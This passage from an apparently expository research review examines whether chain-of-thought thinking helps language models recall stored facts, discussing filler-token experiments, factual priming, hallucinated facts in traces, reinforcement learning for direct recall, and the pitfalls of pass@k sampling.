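The choice of filler can matter a great deal. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests several kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B with three artificial tasks. Every kind helped with counting variables, but none helped with arithmetic. On a version of four-digit multiplication where the model already scored 90.6%, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to almost zero. None of these tasks tests factual recall, but the results suggest that testing one filler phrase gives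 only a rough estimate of what extra computation can do, and a better filler might close more of the gap with real thinking.

It is also unclear what the model computes during the filler. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate results at filler dots, and they found that filler also helps Kimi K2.5, an open model trained to reason, when an empty thought suppresses its reasoning. But their tasks require a calculation or a spelling step, often on top of recall, and recalling a single fact has no intermediate result to look for. The padding theorems imply that filler makes a computation wider but not deeper, so perhaps the model tries the same lookup at many positions and combines the results, though nobody has confirmed this.

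Gekhman and Herzig illustrate the effect with the question of when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after a thinking trace that contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web, which the model couldn't do. It also answered 2018 after long filler text, but not after a single "Let me think." This example is weak evidence, because a model that vaguely associates the event with recent years could easily move between 2018 and 2019 by chance.

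### Nine kings of Nepal

Thinking traces for simple questions mostly list candidate answers, describe a search the model can't perform, or state facts related to the question. They rarely contain a chain of reasoning. Gekhman and Herzig suspected that stating related facts makes the answer easier to recall, and they call this effect factual priming. The idea comes from a 1975 psychological theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to retrieve.

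To isolate the facts from the rest of the trace, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract every self-contained factual statement. They then removed statements that only restated the question or that linked the question to the correct answer or to the model's own answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining list either in place of its thinking or as extra text in the prompt with thinking off. For comparison, they gave it meaningless text of the same length.

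The facts did much better than the meaningless text in both versions and recovered most of the gain from thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a short list of facts worked as well as keeping the full trace. The version with thinking off is more informative because it shows that the facts help even when the model isn't in the mode it was trained to use for hard questions.

The filter could still leak the answer, because it kept statements that mention the answer without connecting it to the question. If the question is who wrote a certain novel, the filter would keep a statement about another book by the same author. The author's name is then in the context, and the model only has to recognise it, as in a multiple-choice test. Gekhman and Herzig therefore tried a stricter filter, which removed every statement that mentioned the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the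 remaining facts still helped clearly more than filler. So part of the benefit may come from having the answer in the context, and part comes from facts that don't contain it.

Gekhman and Herzig illustrate priming with the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and Herzig then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

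In a Google Research post about the study, Gekhman and Herzig compare the nine kings to a "semantic warm-up". But the example may not be pure recall. There are two ways the model could have stored what it needed:

- The training text described Birendra as the tenth king of Nepal, and the model stored that as one fact. Listing the others then helps it to recall this fact, which is what priming means.
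- The model stored only who succeeded whom. That Birendra was the tenth then follows by counting, and the list is a derivation with nine links, much like the chain of lighthouses.

On the second account, the list also makes the question easier, because once nine kings are in the context, the model only has to recall who came next. A tester could check this by naming the ninth king and asking for his successor, with thinking off. If the model gets this right but still can't answer when asked for the tenth king by number, the list probably helped by removing the need to count.

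The results on EntityQuestions are better evidence for priming, because a model can't work out who wrote a book by counting. Some inference is still possible. For example, a model could use a musician's country, genre and decade to narrow down the record labels until one stands out. Recall and derivation are hard to separate in such cases, because the related facts both cue the answer and rule out alternatives.

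### When a recalled fact is false

The related facts a model writes can also be wrong. Gekhman and Herzig used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in up to 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was false. They dropped traces that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute.

| | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after traces with a false fact |
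|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap arises because the model is more likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong when a question is about something obscure, even if the first mistake doesn't lead to the second. To control for this, Gekhman and Herzig also compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten hallucinated and ten clean traces, leaving out those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the success rate after hallucinated traces against the rate after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

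If these lines pass close to zero, a model that answers a question correctly after 50% of clean traces would answer it correctly after about 42 or 43% of the others. This effect is far smaller than it appears in the table, especially for EntityQuestions.

Even the smaller effect is a little uncertain, because noise alone can produce a slope below 1. With as few as ten traces of a kind, luck will push some of the clean rates too high and others too low. A question with a very high clean rate has probably had good luck, so its other rate will tend to be lower. The opposite happens at the bottom of the scale, and the fitted line becomes too flat. The average difference between the two rates would be a safer measure. It is also possible that some true facts counted as false, since the instructions told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. (The researchers checked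 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them.)

A false fact in a trace and a wrong answer might also share a cause. If a trace starts by confusing two people with the same name, both the related facts and the answer will be wrong, and correcting one of the facts might not help. To measure directly how false facts affect answers, one could replace a true fact in a clean trace with a false one and let the model answer again. In the experiment with the small Qwen model, the model tended to follow a wrong answer planted after its own correct steps, which suggests that a planted false fact would often lead to a wrong answer too.

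Gekhman and Herzig also calculated how much accuracy would improve if a system used only the better traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, it would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% if the system selected traces that state some facts, and to 31.3% if all the facts also had to be correct. On EntityQuestions, it would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. Such a system would need web search to check the facts, so the improvement wouldn't come from the model's stored knowledge alone, and it would usually be simpler to search for the answer itself. Gekhman and Herzig suggest rewarding models for such traces during training, which would make more sense because the search would then be needed only during training.

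### Other tests of thinking and recall

The benefit isn't specific to Google's models or to these two question sets. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. To suppress thinking in the three open models, they inserted an empty thought. They also tried adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt while thinking was on. These are the TriviaQA scores:

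| Model | Empty thought | Thinking | Thinking, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |

With an empty thought, the open models scored 6.9 points lower on average across both sets. Some of that drop may come from the empty thought itself, which also lowered scores in *S1Arena-MM*. The smallest model gained almost nothing from thinking, so weaker models don't always benefit most. A very small model may have stored too few facts for better recall to help much.

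The extra instruction added only 0.8 points on average. On mathematics problems, it slightly lowered the scores of the three open models. Ma and Hewitt infer that models have learned in training to reason well about mathematics but don't automatically write the text that would best help them recall facts. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this account very well, because the instruction raised its mathematics score by 1.2 points, more than it raised either recall score.

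Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a smaller benefit from thinking, about 2 points overall. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, the hardest covering facts such as the research field of a computer scientist whom hardly anyone cites. The benefit was largest at the third and fourth levels and disappeared at the seventh, although the best models still answered 22–28% of those questions. Li concludes that thinking helps models retrieve facts but can't make up for facts they never stored. Averaging over all levels hides much of this effect, because models can already answer the easiest questions directly and have not stored most of the hardest facts.

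Li's comparison covers models available by April 2026. No one seems to have published recall tests of this kind on models released since mid-2026, some of which don't let users turn thinking off.

### Can training replace writing?

If a model can recall a stored fact only after writing other text first, developers could try to train it to recall the fact directly. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable and the others less probable.

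Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with thinking on, rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions regardless of what the thinking contained. Its score on the TriviaQA test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also improved on question sets it had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, where the questions require more than one fact. Its SimpleQA score stayed very low, at 3.5% before training and 4.1% after. When answers had to match the exact wording of a reference answer, TriviaQA accuracy rose by 27.1 points, but much of that gain came from the model learning to reply in the expected form.

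Training hardly changed the reasoning traces. Their average length on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model generated Tagore as a candidate, then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling". In many of the questions that the model got right only after training, the answer appeared earlier in the trace. This looks more like better recall than better reasoning, so the trace may not have been necessary.

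In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer at once, without chain-of-thought. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They removed any test question about a fact that also occurred in training. This was about 5% of the TriviaQA test questions, so such overlap could explain a little of Ma and Hewitt's gain. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

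| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 39.1% |
| PopQA (often about obscure subjects) | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches the average over all twelve combinations of model and question set, including SimpleQA. The models gained nothing on SimpleQA and about 10 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms, on the other three question sets.

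Training on one set of questions usually raised scores on the others, apart from SimpleQA. A model with 72 billion weights also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Ordinary training on pairs of questions and answers helped much less with facts that weren't in the training set. None of these methods could have taught the models the answers to the test questions, so the models must have become better at producing facts they had already stored, or at guessing.

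Asking the original models to think step by step also helped, but less than reinforcement learning and not in every case. This is limited evidence that training improves recall of stored facts more than written reasoning does, because the researchers trained the models for direct recall but only instructed them to think. A model with a trained thinking mode might gain much more from thinking step by step.

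Training can probably replace some chain-of-thought, at least for answers that the model already gives occasionally. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward, and on SimpleQA the models gave too few. With thinking on, a model might find answers that it almost never gives directly, and training could then reward it for giving them directly. Gekhman and Herzig similarly suggest that training could encourage the rare correct answers that a model can reach by thinking.

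To find out how far training can replace written thinking, researchers would have to train a model to recall facts directly and then turn its thinking on. If thinking no longer raised its scores, training would have replaced it. In the closest available result, the "think step-by-step" instruction still added 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions after Ma and Hewitt's training. But the model's thinking was on with or without the instruction, so this shows only that its thinking could still improve.

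### What a hundred wrong answers can show

Gekhman and Herzig call some of the answers that thinking brings up "effectively unreachable" without it. But 100 samples can show only that these answers are rare without thinking. A model that gives the right answer 0.5% of the time will fail all 100 attempts about 61% of the time ($0.995^{100}$). Even a success rate of almost 3% is compatible with 100 failures at the usual 95% confidence level.

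Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 direct answers to each test question. Among the questions that the model had got wrong when it gave its most probable answer, the trained model correctly answered about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples. It also correctly answered 6–13% of those with no correct samples, although training had included none of these facts. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but most probably the model had stored many of the answers and gave them too rarely for them to appear in 128 samples. *Inside-Out* likewise found hidden knowledge on questions where all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong.

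Such questions were also surprisingly useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a model only on questions it had answered incorrectly in all 128 samples, about 18% of the training data, and got 83% of the improvement that the full data gave. Training only on questions the model usually answered correctly gave 31%. With more attempts during training, the model sometimes got one of the hard questions right, and the reward then made that answer more common.

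Sampling settings can also make an answer look unreachable. Many programs sample only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability called top-p. If a model gives "Lisbon" a probability of 85% and "Porto" 12%, a top-p of 0.95 keeps both. With a top-p of 0.8, "Lisbon" alone reaches the limit, so the model never answers "Porto", however many samples are drawn.

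Part of the largest gain in Gekhman and Herzig's study, the near-doubling of pass@k for Qwen3-32B, may come from the sampling settings. For that model, they followed its developers' advice and set top-p to 0.95 with thinking on and 0.8 with thinking off. The stricter limit must have removed some rare answers when thinking was off. The settings can't explain the gains of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the same settings in both modes.

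Because pass@k rewards guessing, part of the gap may come from more varied guesses. With thinking off, a model may give nearly the same wrong answer every time. With thinking on, each trace brings up different candidates, so the final answers vary more. Suppose a model has no information about which of 50 names is right, and it gives the right one 0.1% of the time without thinking and 1% of the time with it. Its pass@1 stays negligible, but its pass@100 rises from about 10% to 63%, even though it has recalled nothing in either case. Questions about years are especially prone to this, as with Pennington.

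Guessing can't explain all of the improvement, because single answers improved too, by about 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA-Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions, where the answers are hard to guess. Thinking also recovered many facts by the stricter standard of Calderon and colleagues, which a lucky guess would rarely meet. So thinking improves recall, but it is less certain how much of the extra gap at high $k$ comes from recall and how much from more varied answers. Counting the different answers a model gives in each mode would help separate the two.

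The same measure has led to an apparently opposite conclusion about mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more likely and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. This is disputed, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim for training organised as a curriculum.

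The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training, letting them write out their reasoning both times, while Gekhman and Herzig compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Writing out reasoning could let a model answer more questions even if the training that improved its writing did not. The results on factual recall fit this pattern, since the advantage of Yang and colleagues' trained models also shrank considerably by $k = 256$.

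To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. They also acknowledge that with an astronomically large $k$, even random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution. A question about a spouse or a record label leaves no reasoning to check, and a remembered name looks exactly like a lucky guess. A tester has to rely on how often the name comes up, so a majority of correct answers is much stronger evidence of recall than one in a hundred.
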